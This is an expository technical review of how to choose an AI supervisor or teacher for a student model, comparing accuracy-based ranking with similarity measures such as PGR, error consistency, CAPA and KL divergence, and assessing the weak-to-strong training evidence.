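# Trading supervisor accuracy against dissimilarity when choosing AI supervisors

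## How a student learns from an imperfect supervisor

Developers often train one AI model, the student, on labels, answers or scores produced by another, the supervisor. (In distillation, which trains a model to reproduce another model's output, the supervisor is called the teacher.) They do this mainly because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, while a language model can produce them in bulk. But the supervisor gets some answers wrong, and the student trains on those too.

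In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a theoretical study of how to choose a supervisor for a given student, Li and Cai (2026) argue that developers should generally not rank candidates by their error rates, because what matters is how much of a supervisor's error ends up in the student. Suppose one candidate answers 85% of test questions correctly and fails on much the same questions as the student, while another answers 80% correctly and fails on different ones. The second might produce a better student even though the first gives better labels.

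*Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages* (2026) reports a small experiment that trained the same search model four times, each time with a different teacher, and scored teachers and students on one benchmark. The higher a teacher scored, the lower its student scored. The teachers scored 72.9, 72.3, 71.0 and 69.5, and their students scored 61.6, 62.5, 64.0 and 64.5, respectively. This is evidence against ranking supervisors by accuracy, but the experiment did not measure how much each teacher differed from the student, so it leaves open what to rank by instead.

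Developers in 2026 choose AI supervisors for labelling, distillation and grading. Labelling is the clearest case, in which a language model annotates examples and another model trains on them. Mistral AI's recipe for a family of small open models, described in *Ministral 3* (2026), uses both distillation and grading. During pretraining, the long first phase of training on general data, the small models learn to match the word-by-word probabilities of a 24-billion-parameter parent. During fine-tuning, they learn from a different, stronger teacher. Later, a reward model ranks pairs of responses, and a language model grades answers against a list of criteria, with the share of criteria met used as the reward. Mistral found that a stronger teacher did not produce a stronger student in pretraining, but did afterwards.

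*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also found that, in pretraining, giving the teacher more parameters or more training data could make the student worse. Larger teachers aren't reliably better either when students train on a teacher's written reasoning. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often helped their students less than one with 32 billion. But a teacher that differs more from its student isn't always better. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher closer to the student can work better than a stronger one in on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades each token.

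### Weak-to-strong training

Much of the research on imperfect supervisors uses weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable model labels data for a more capable one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure at OpenAI as an analogy for a problem people may one day have, which is supervising models more capable than themselves. The less capable model stands in for the person. The procedure has four steps.

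1. Split a dataset in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, using clean labels, meaning labels known to be correct. This model is the supervisor.
2. Let the supervisor label the second half, which it has not seen. On language tasks the team kept the supervisor's probabilities for each answer instead of a single verdict.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the second half with the supervisor's labels. This is the student.
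4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on clean labels, and compare the two copies and the supervisor on fresh test questions.

The copy from the last step is the elicited student. It reflects the view that a large pretrained model has already learned most of what a task requires, and that fine-tuning on a modest number of labels brings out that ability. Burns and colleagues called this elicitation. If so, a weak supervisor could be enough, because its labels need only make clear which task the student should perform. The elicited student's accuracy is then an estimate of the best the student can do without learning anything new from its supervisor.

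The 2023 results are dated, since they concern models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier, but they shaped how the field frames the problem. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the elicited student's. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from about zero with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On a third task, predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap.

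Researchers still use the procedure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set a team of Claude agents to improve it on a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods in the production training of a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it added half a point, which was within the noise. The study changed only the training method and kept the supervisor the same. Choosing a different supervisor is a separate way to improve the student, and its results need to be measured more carefully.

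### Three ways to score the outcome

The simplest score is final accuracy, the share of test questions that the student gets right after training. A second is the gain over the student's starting accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used this one: their students started at 75.1% on average and gained 7.4 points from weak-to-strong training. The third is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues defined. Write *W* for the supervisor's accuracy, *F* for the student's final accuracy and *C* for the accuracy of the elicited student. Then

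$$\text{PGR} = \frac{F - W}{C - W}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it matches the copy trained on clean labels.

Which supervisor is better can depend on which of these scores is used. In an example with invented figures, a student starts at 60%, would reach 90% with clean labels, and has two possible supervisors.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
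|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 80% | 65% |
| Student's final accuracy | 84% | 80% |
| Gain over starting accuracy | 24 points | 20 points |
| Performance gap recovered | 4/10 = 40% | 15/25 = 60% |

Supervisor B wins on PGR by a wide margin and leaves the developer with a worse model. The formula makes this easy to see when rearranged:

$$\text{PGR} = 1 - \frac{C - F}{C - W}$$

The top of the fraction is how far the trained student falls short of the elicited one, and the bottom is how far the supervisor does. Replacing A with B raises the student's shortfall from 6 points to 10, a factor of 1.7, but raises the supervisor's from 10 to 25, a factor of 2.5. PGR goes up whenever the supervisor's shortfall grows by a larger factor than the student's. A bad enough supervisor can therefore have a high PGR simply because it left so much room for improvement.

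The same thing happens in published results. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, distilled a 4-billion-parameter student from larger models of the same family. In one comparison, the student reached 34.48% accuracy with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and 33.66% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, but it recovered a larger share of the gap with the smaller teacher (69.7% against 67.2%). Their gap runs from the student's starting accuracy to the teacher's accuracy, so the formula differs from the one above, but the problem is again that the denominator changes with the supervisor. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the 0.8-point difference between the students may not hold if the runs are repeated.

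PGR also misleads when used to compare students. In an image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues, one supervisor with 56.6% accuracy trained two students. The weaker student reached 60.7% and recovered 57.8% of its gap. The stronger student reached 64.2% but recovered only 41.5%, because its ceiling was much higher. PGR works well for its intended purpose, which is comparing training methods while the supervisor and student stay fixed. *W* and *C* are then constants, so PGR ranks the methods exactly as final accuracy would.

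Gain over the starting accuracy is a safer measure. For one student on one test, the starting accuracy is the same for every candidate supervisor, so the supervisor that produces the largest gain also produces the highest final accuracy. Gain also shows when training did harm, which PGR can miss. On chess puzzles, some of the strong students that Burns and colleagues trained with much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than they were with no fine-tuning. Gain is harder to interpret when a study pools many students or tasks, since a student that goes from 50% to 70% has gained more than one that goes from 80% to 90% but is still less accurate. This matters for interpreting the finding by Goel and colleagues that students gained more on tasks where supervisor and student were less alike.

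A student's improvement over its supervisor is an even worse guide. Li and Cai prove that, for a simplified linear student, choosing supervisors to maximise this improvement can leave the student arbitrarily far from the best result available. A developer who wants the best student therefore has to compare supervisors by the final accuracy of the students they produce, using the same test and starting point for each student.

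### Two reasons a dissimilar supervisor might help

A supervisor that errs differently from the student could be useful because it has complementary knowledge, which means it gets some questions right that the student would get wrong, for reasons that carry over to new questions. For example, a small model fine-tuned on tax questions may have the right thresholds and deadlines where a larger general model has them wrong. A supervisor that fails wherever the student fails has no complementary knowledge, no matter how accurate it is on other questions.

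Goel and colleagues tried to separate this from elicitation. They sorted test questions into four groups, according to whether the supervisor was right or wrong and whether the elicited student was right or wrong, and measured the accuracy of the student from weak-to-strong training on each group. Where only the elicited student was right, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time. The supervisor was wrong on all of these questions, so the correct answers came from abilities the student already had. Where only the supervisor was right, the trained student was right 42.2% of the time, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. That figure probably overstates the supervisor's contribution somewhat, because the elicited student comes from one training run, and a second run on clean labels would presumably get some of the same questions right without the supervisor's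 help.

Apart from any difference in knowledge, a dissimilar supervisor might also help because the student may be unable to copy its mistakes. With unlimited data and enough capacity, a student trained to match its supervisor would also learn its errors, but real training stops well short of that. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a student with few training examples cannot reproduce its supervisor exactly, even when both are the same kind of model. What the student does learn depends on which patterns are easy for it.

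Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers on science questions. In one version, the supervisors used a subset of the student's features, so the student could in principle reproduce every mistake, and it ended up little better than its supervisor. In the other version, the researchers randomly flipped correct labels until they were exactly as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels, and the student did far better than the labels it was trained on. Random flips follow no pattern in the questions that the student could learn, so over thousands of examples the correct labels outweighed the wrong ones. Li and Cai give a numerical example of the same effect in their linear setting, using two sets of supervisors that both have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors are of a kind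 the student can represent.

The two reasons set different limits on how good the student can become. Mistakes that the student cannot copy do less damage, but this alone can at best make the student as good as one trained on clean labels. Complementary knowledge can take the student further. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, students trained on clean labels scored 86.3% on average, while a model that was right wherever either the elicited student or the supervisor was right would have scored 89.2%.

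They also call for different supervisors. A developer looking for complementary knowledge wants a candidate that is strong where the student is weak. One worried about copied mistakes wants a supervisor whose errors are hard for the student to learn, and random errors fit that description well. But adding random errors to a supervisor's labels makes the labels worse and teaches the student nothing, even though it makes the supervisor differ more from the student. When two models disagree on a fifth of the questions, a developer can't tell from the disagreement alone whether it comes from knowledge, a learnable bias or noise.

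## Measuring how different a supervisor is from its student

How often two models disagree depends heavily on how accurate they are, so it doesn't by itself show how different they are. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and make mistakes independently. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on another 1%, so their results match on 82%. If each were only 50% accurate, with mistakes still independent, their results would match on 50%. A developer who chose the supervisor that disagreed most with a fairly accurate student would therefore tend to pick an inaccurate one, whether or not the student could learn anything from it.

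### Error consistency

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) tested whether image classifiers make the same mistakes as people. Their score, error consistency, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It adapts Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure how far two raters agree.

Write $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the observed agreement, meaning the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two accuracies. The agreement expected from unrelated models is

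$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and error consistency is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A score of 0 means the models share mistakes as often as unrelated models would. A positive score means they share mistakes more often than that, and a negative score means they do so less often.

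In an invented example, a student gets 70 of 100 questions right, and two possible supervisors each get 80 right.

| | More similar supervisor | Less similar supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | 54 |
| Only the supervisor right | 18 | 26 |
| Only the student right | 8 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Expected agreement | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Error consistency | 0.32 | −0.11 |

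When accuracies are fixed, as here, a lower score always means more questions that only the supervisor gets right. The supervisor could have complementary knowledge on those questions.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that two equally accurate models would score 0.3 if one copied the other's result on 30% of questions and answered the rest independently. Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people scored 0.33 on average, a standard network and a person scored 0.07, and two networks with quite different designs scored 0.71.

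However, error consistency only partly corrects for accuracy. A model with 95% accuracy and one with 60% can match on at most 65% of questions, and chance alone would give 59%, so their error consistency cannot exceed 0.15. If one model is perfect, the score is 0 no matter what the other does. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low error consistency that earlier work found between people and image classifiers to such accuracy gaps. Likewise, a candidate supervisor far more accurate than the student will look dissimilar even if it correctly answers every question that the student answers correctly. Klein and colleagues recommend comparing models of similar accuracy where possible, and note that their concerns also apply to Goel and colleagues' variant for language models.

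### CAPA

Goel and colleagues designed that variant, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), to fix two problems with error consistency. Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, and it ignores how confident each model is. For example, if one model splits its probability 51% to 49% between two options and another splits it 49% to 51%, their predictions are nearly identical, but error consistency treats them as opposite answers.

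CAPA keeps the same overall formula and changes both terms. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $|D|$ is their number, $O(x)$ is the set of options for question $x$, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. Expected agreement becomes

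$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and $|O(x)|$ is the number of options. The first part is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong, multiplied by the chance that they land on the same wrong option if wrong answers spread evenly. Then

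$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Goel and colleagues work through an example with two questions, each with two options. The first option is correct on question 1, and the second is correct on question 2.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Chance of the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| Question 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

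Observed agreement is the average of the last column, 0.61. Model 1 gives the correct options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and model 2 gives them 0.7 and 0.4, so both average 0.55. Expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.21. Error consistency for the same pair is 1, because both models choose the first option each time, which is right on the first question and wrong on the second.

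Treating different wrong answers as disagreement can also change the score a lot. Suppose the questions in the earlier example had four options and each model assigned probability 1 to the answer it chose. The student and the more similar supervisor were both wrong on 12 questions. CAPA would be 0.38 if they gave the same wrong answer on all 12, and 0.10 if they never did. Error consistency would be 0.32 in both cases.

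A two-option task has only one wrong answer, so CAPA differs from error consistency there only in using the models' probabilities. Goel and colleagues converted every task in their weak-to-strong experiments to two options and found that using the probabilities added little. CAPA's advantage seems modest even with more options. In another of their experiments, language models marked other models' answers and gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. They measured similarity on questions with up to ten options, and its correlation with the marks averaged 0.90 with CAPA and 0.85 with error consistency.

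Because CAPA uses probabilities, it also makes hesitant models look different from every model, even exact copies of themselves. For example, a model might be right on 80% of two-option questions and always give its chosen answer a probability of 0.8. Its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.68 and its expected agreement is about 0.56, so its CAPA is only 0.26. This matters when candidates include both base models, which have only been through pretraining, and models fine-tuned to follow instructions, since Goel and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models were overconfident. A developer can check for the problem by recalculating CAPA with a probability of 1 for each chosen answer.

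### What counts as chance

CAPA's formula assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options, but in practice models choose some wrong options more often than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found that wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread would imply.

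Tieman and Markou instead estimate chance agreement from the wrong answers that other models give to the same questions. CAPA is higher than their score for the same pair of models, so a small positive CAPA may only mean that both models chose a tempting wrong option. But the two scores rank pairs of models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 1.00 across eight benchmarks. CAPA's assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly across the options therefore matters little for ranking supervisors, but more for deciding whether a supervisor's errors are unrelated to the student's.

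Question difficulty causes a similar problem, because both error consistency and CAPA calculate chance agreement from overall accuracy, as if every question were equally hard. Suppose two models each get 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones right, on a test with equal numbers of both. Even if their mistakes are unrelated within each group, both models will fail mostly on hard questions, and their error consistency will be 0.21.

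Kim and colleagues use a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This suits their purpose of finding out whether models from different companies fail in the same way. It is less useful for choosing a supervisor, because it leaves out every question that only the supervisor gets right.

### Comparing probabilities and wording

Researchers who work on distillation more often compare models' probabilities directly, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options $v$, it is

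$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical, has no upper limit, and depends on which distribution comes first. For question 1 above, it is 0.12 from model 1 to model 2 and 0.15 in the other direction. Jensen-Shannon measures compare each distribution with the average of the two, so they have an upper limit and don't depend on the order.

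Neither measure uses the correct answers, so neither corrects for accuracy. Two strong models will look similar because both put most of their probability on the right option. Goel and colleagues rejected Jensen-Shannon distance for this reason, although it showed the same trend as CAPA in their weak-to-strong experiments, with more noise.

In on-policy distillation, researchers often compare the likeliest next tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, take the $k$ likeliest tokens for each model at every step $t$ of the student's answer, and average the share that appears in both sets:

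$$\text{overlap ratio} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{|S_t \cap T_t|}{k}\right]$$

$S_t$ is the student's set, $T_t$ is the teacher's, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over steps. If the student's four likeliest tokens are "so", "thus", "then" and "we", and the teacher's are "so", "hence", "we" and "now", the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Both models may still be about to reach the same correct answer. Overlap measures how similarly two models write, which can differ a great deal from how often they get the same problems right. Li and colleagues compared two teachers with broadly similar scores on competition mathematics, and the one that scored somewhat lower overlapped more with the student.

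The overlap ratio counts every token in the set equally, even though a model may give nearly all its probability to one of them. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) therefore also adds up the probability that each model gives to the shared tokens. *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (2026) combines a KL divergence over the likeliest tokens with a measure of coverage, which is how much of the teacher's probability falls on tokens that are already likely under the student. High coverage means that the teacher mostly reorders tokens the student might have produced, while low coverage means that the teacher gives most of its probability to tokens the student would hardly ever produce.

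| Measure | Needs correct answers | Corrects for accuracy | Separates different wrong answers | Uses probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right or both wrong | Yes | No | No | No |
| Error consistency | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Same answer when both wrong | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| CAPA | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| KL and Jensen-Shannon | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Next-token overlap | No | No | Does not apply | Only to rank tokens |

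### Similarity before training and misfit after it

A developer can measure any of these before training the student. Misfit is how much the trained student still disagrees with its supervisor, so a developer has to train a student before using misfit to choose a supervisor. A student that starts out very different from its supervisor ends up with low misfit if it learns to copy the supervisor closely, and high misfit if it keeps most of its own answers. Theoretical work connects misfit to how far the student surpasses its supervisor.

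The measured difference also depends on which version of the student the developer compares with the supervisor. Goel and colleagues used the student as it was before weak-to-strong training. That student may fail some questions only because it has not yet learned what the task requires. A supervisor that answers them correctly will then look different from the student, even though a few clean labels would remove the difference. Comparing the supervisor with the elicited student avoids this problem but requires more clean labels and an extra training run.

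### Limits of the score

CAPA generally does not reach −1 for models that always disagree. If one model is right on 90% of two-option questions and another always gives the opposite answer, observed agreement is 0 and expected agreement is 0.18, so the score is −0.18 / 0.82 = −0.22. Goel and colleagues offer a rescaled version for negative values, but consider the problem unimportant for models trained to be accurate, since these always agree to some extent.

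A more serious limitation is that they built CAPA for multiple-choice questions. For short free answers, they suggest counting exact matches and setting expected agreement to the product of the two accuracies, since two models will rarely give the same wrong answer by chance. They leave essays and long reasoning as an open problem. Tieman and Markou measure whether two models' responses to open-ended prompts compress better together than apart, after allowing for length and the characters used. Across 38 models, pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, though the relationship was modest (average partial correlation −0.22).

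The score also depends on the questions. Goel and colleagues found that similarity varied much more between tasks than between pairs of models on the same task. A developer should therefore measure it on questions like those the student will face, and may find that the candidates' scores are close. Small differences are hard to detect. Klein and colleagues estimate that with 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval around an error consistency of 0.5 is about 0.2 wide. Comparing candidates on the same questions helps, because the interval for the difference between two models can be narrower than their separate intervals suggest, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes in a study of vision models.

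Finally, a low score shows that two models differ, but not which is right. Error consistency and CAPA are symmetric, so swapping the supervisor and the student does not change the score. In the example with 100 questions, the student and the more similar supervisor would still have an error consistency of 0.32 if they swapped roles, but the number of questions that only the supervisor gets right would fall from 18 to 8.

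## Whether more dissimilar supervisors go with larger gains

Students tend to gain more from weak-to-strong training on tasks where they are less similar to their supervisors. Goel and colleagues found this in the main experiment on the question, which covered 12 pairs of language models and 15 tasks. But most of the variation in their data is between tasks, so the result is much weaker evidence about which supervisor to choose for a given task.

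### The experiment

Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-2 and a small Llama 3.2 were the supervisors, with about 1 to 3 billion parameters each. The paper's setup description lists the 1-billion-parameter Llama, but the results name the 3-billion-parameter one, which the researchers probably used. The students were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every supervisor trained every student on each of 15 tasks, for a total of 180 runs.

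The tasks included answering science questions, reading comprehension, judging the sentiment of tweets and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The researchers gave every question two options, the right answer and a wrong one picked at random. Each task had 1,000 validation questions, 5,000 test questions and 10,000 training questions, and they split the training questions about equally between supervisor and student.

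Before weak-to-strong training, Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how similar the supervisor and student were on the validation questions. They estimated the student's starting accuracy by training a two-way classifier on top of the student model.

The students did not simply copy their labels. They trained with a confidence-weighted loss, which Burns and colleagues had proposed in 2023:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

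Here $f$ is the probability that the student gives to one of the two options, $f_w$ is the supervisor's probability for that option, and $\hat f$ is the student's current answer, converted to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's prediction moves away from a target. The weight $\alpha$ rises during the first part of training.

In effect, the student trains towards a blend of the two answers, $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat f$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.4 and the student favours an option to which the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3. The target for that option is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58, so the student keeps its answer. If the supervisor gave the option only 0.05, the target would be 0.43, and the student would move towards the other option. The loss therefore lets the student keep its answer when the supervisor disagrees only weakly, whether that answer is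 right or wrong. Students trained without this loss might depend on their supervisors differently.

### Similarity and gain

The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. Some of this presumably comes from accuracy alone. When a supervisor is far more accurate than its student, the student has more to learn, and CAPA also tends to be low because it corrects only partly for accuracy. After controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, Goel and colleagues found a weaker correlation of −0.35 (p < 0.01). Based on the squared correlations, similarity alone accounts for about 72% of the variation in gain, but only about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

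The average accuracies were as follows.

| | Accuracy | Points above the start |
|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 75.1% | |
| Supervisor | 79.2% | 4.1 |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% | 7.4 |
| Elicited student | 86.3% | 11.2 |
| Supervisor or elicited student right | 89.2% | 14.1 |

The order was the same across the tasks. Reaching the 89.2% in the last row would require knowing which of the two models to trust on each question, so that row doesn't describe a real model. Goel and colleagues propose it as a new estimate of the ceiling on weak-to-strong training, replacing the elicited student's accuracy. This estimate is probably a little too high, since any second model would get a few of the elicited student's mistakes right by luck.

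### Where the trained student's correct answers came from

The contributions of elicitation and complementary knowledge depend on how many questions fall into each of the four groups that Goel and colleagues compared. The shares in the table below follow from the average accuracies above and do not appear in their paper. For example, the supervisor adds 89.2 − 86.3 = 2.9 points to what the elicited student gets right, so the supervisor alone is right on about 3% of questions.

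| Who is right | Share of test questions | Trained student's accuracy on test questions | Trained student's accuracy on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76% | 97% | 98% |
| Only the elicited student | 10% | 71.9% | 56% |
| Only the supervisor | 3% | 42.2% | 59% |
| Neither | 11% | 12% | 9% |

The trained student is right in 71.9% of the cases where only the elicited student is right (the retention rate) and in 42.2% of the cases where only the supervisor is right (the uptake rate). The 12% in the last row is roughly what retraining on different examples would produce by chance.

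Elicitation contributed much more to the student's final accuracy than complementary knowledge did. The student was right on 71.9% of a group that makes up 10% of the test, which is worth about 7.2 points of accuracy. Uptake was worth only about 1.2 points, partly because the rate was lower but mainly because the group is so small. (These figures are approximate. Adding up all four groups gives an accuracy of 83.9%, not the reported 82.5%, probably because the researchers averaged the rates over tasks without weighting them by the number of questions.)

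By the same arithmetic, the student lost about 2.8 points on questions that only the elicited student got right, and about 1.7 points on questions that only the supervisor got right. It could therefore have gained more by keeping its own correct answers than by learning the supervisor's.

On the training questions, the student agreed with the supervisor about as often as with the elicited student. On new questions, its answers moved back towards those it would have learned to give from clean labels. So the student had learned some of the supervisor's correct answers to the training questions without learning what would have let it answer similar ones. The drop from 59% to 42% roughly measures this failure to generalize.

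Students that took up more from their supervisors also kept less of their own knowledge. Averaged over the four supervisors, Gemma had an uptake rate of 47% and a retention rate of 70%, Llama had 41% and 72%, and Qwen had 38% and 74%. Three students are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if a student cannot easily distinguish its supervisor's correct labels from the wrong ones. Uptake was not consistently lower when the supervisor came from the student's own model family. Gemma's uptake was lowest with the smaller Gemma, but Qwen and Llama each had their second-highest uptake with the supervisor from their own family.

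### What this means for choosing a supervisor

A developer choosing a supervisor compares candidates for one student and one task. The correlation of −0.85, however, mainly reflects differences between tasks, because similarity varied mostly between them. It helps explain why weak-to-strong training works better on some tasks than others, which is how Goel and colleagues present it.

A relationship that holds across tasks can reverse within each task. In an invented example, a student has two possible supervisors on each of two tasks.

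| Task | Supervisor | CAPA | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax questions | A | 0.20 | 12 points |
| Tax questions | B | 0.25 | 14 points |
| Film reviews | A | 0.60 | 2 points |
| Film reviews | B | 0.65 | 4 points |

Across the four runs, the correlation between similarity and gain is −0.95. Yet on both tasks, the more similar supervisor produces a student that scores two points higher. Nothing suggests that the real data look like this, but the published correlations don't rule it out.

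The student's starting accuracy could also produce the correlation, even if complementary knowledge played no part. Suppose a student doesn't know how to do a two-option task and gives each option a probability of 0.5. Its observed and expected agreement with any supervisor are both 0.5, so its CAPA is 0, and it can gain a lot by learning what the task is. A student that starts at 95% accuracy can gain at most 5 points. Controlling for the accuracy gap between student and supervisor removes only part of this effect. A student at 55% with a supervisor at 60% has the same gap as a student at 90% with a supervisor at 95%, but far more room to improve. Controlling for the student's starting accuracy, or for the task, would be a better test.

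The smaller correlation is also less certain than its p-value suggests. The 180 runs share 15 tasks, and runs on the same task have similar results, so they amount to somewhere between 15 and 180 independent observations. With only 15, a partial correlation of −0.35 would have a p-value of about 0.2, and chance could easily explain it. The correlation of −0.85 would still be significant.

The correlation also excludes three supervisors that the researchers first tried, SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They removed these models because the students' gains were negative on some tasks, where the supervisor was less accurate than the student was before training. These cases matter to a developer who is considering giving up accuracy for dissimilarity. If the removed supervisors were also unlike their students, which is plausible given their low accuracy, including them would have weakened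 the correlation. The published result applies to supervisors that are generally more accurate than the student before training.

Less accurate models can still have knowledge that the student lacks. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (2023) compared pairs of pretrained image classifiers and found that even a model as much as 20% less accurate than the student was right on many images that the student got wrong. It also found that these images were concentrated in groups of related classes, as one would expect if the weaker model had areas of expertise. But the negative gains in the removed runs show that such a supervisor's mistakes can hurt the student more than its knowledge helps.

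Goel and colleagues say they found a correlation but did not establish causation. Doing so, they write, would require a way to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable, which is an open problem. Some later work reads the result more broadly. Li and Cai, for example, cite it as evidence that gains from weak-to-strong training depend on how supervisor and student complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. The partial correlation supports this claim about why gains vary, but it does not support using complementarity as a rule for ranking supervisors.

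The same 180 runs could test this more directly. They contain 45 combinations of a student and a task, each with four supervisors. Within each combination, one could check whether the less similar of two equally accurate supervisors produced the student with the higher final accuracy. The main difficulty is that the supervisors' similarity scores are so close together that any effect would be hard to detect.

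### Studies that varied the supervisor

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came closer to the developer's choice. They kept the student fixed on each task, varied the supervisor and recorded the trained student's final error. They did this in three settings:

- 150 small transformers supervised a larger one in predicting properties of molecules.
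- 22 models that turn text into vectors supervised a stronger model of the same kind on moral judgements.
- 28 language models supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension.

The measure of difference compares the models' internal representations instead of their answers. It is roughly how much of the information the student mainly relies on is missing from the supervisor's representation. In all three settings, the more of this information the supervisor lacked, the higher the student's final error was. This goes against a simple rule that more dissimilar supervisors are better. However, the supervisors also differed in quality. The 150 transformers, for instance, had between 1 and 50 passes of pretraining, and a barely trained model presumably lacks more of this information and also gives worse labels. The result may therefore partly show that better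 supervisors produce better students.

Two studies also favour stronger supervisors, though neither result is directly about dissimilarity. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion parameters. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained students on several supervisors at once, using a procedure that learned how much weight to give each one. The more accurate supervisors received more weight. A larger or more accurate supervisor may also be more similar to a strong student, so these results can't show whether the supervisor's strength or its similarity to the student helped.

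In contrast, *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that students tended to do better when they shared a smaller proportion of the supervisor's features. It trained one image model to estimate people's ages from photographs, using each of five ResNet supervisors in turn, and the pattern appeared on both benchmarks it used. One was PGR, which is unreliable for comparing supervisors. The other was a copy of the student trained directly on the clean labels that the supervisor had learned from. With the number of labels fixed, that copy is the same for every supervisor, so this comparison ranks supervisors by the student's final error. The result supports choosing a dissimilar supervisor, but it rests on five related models and one task. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for data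 in which some features are misleading, but it measures the student's improvement over the supervisor rather than the student's final error.

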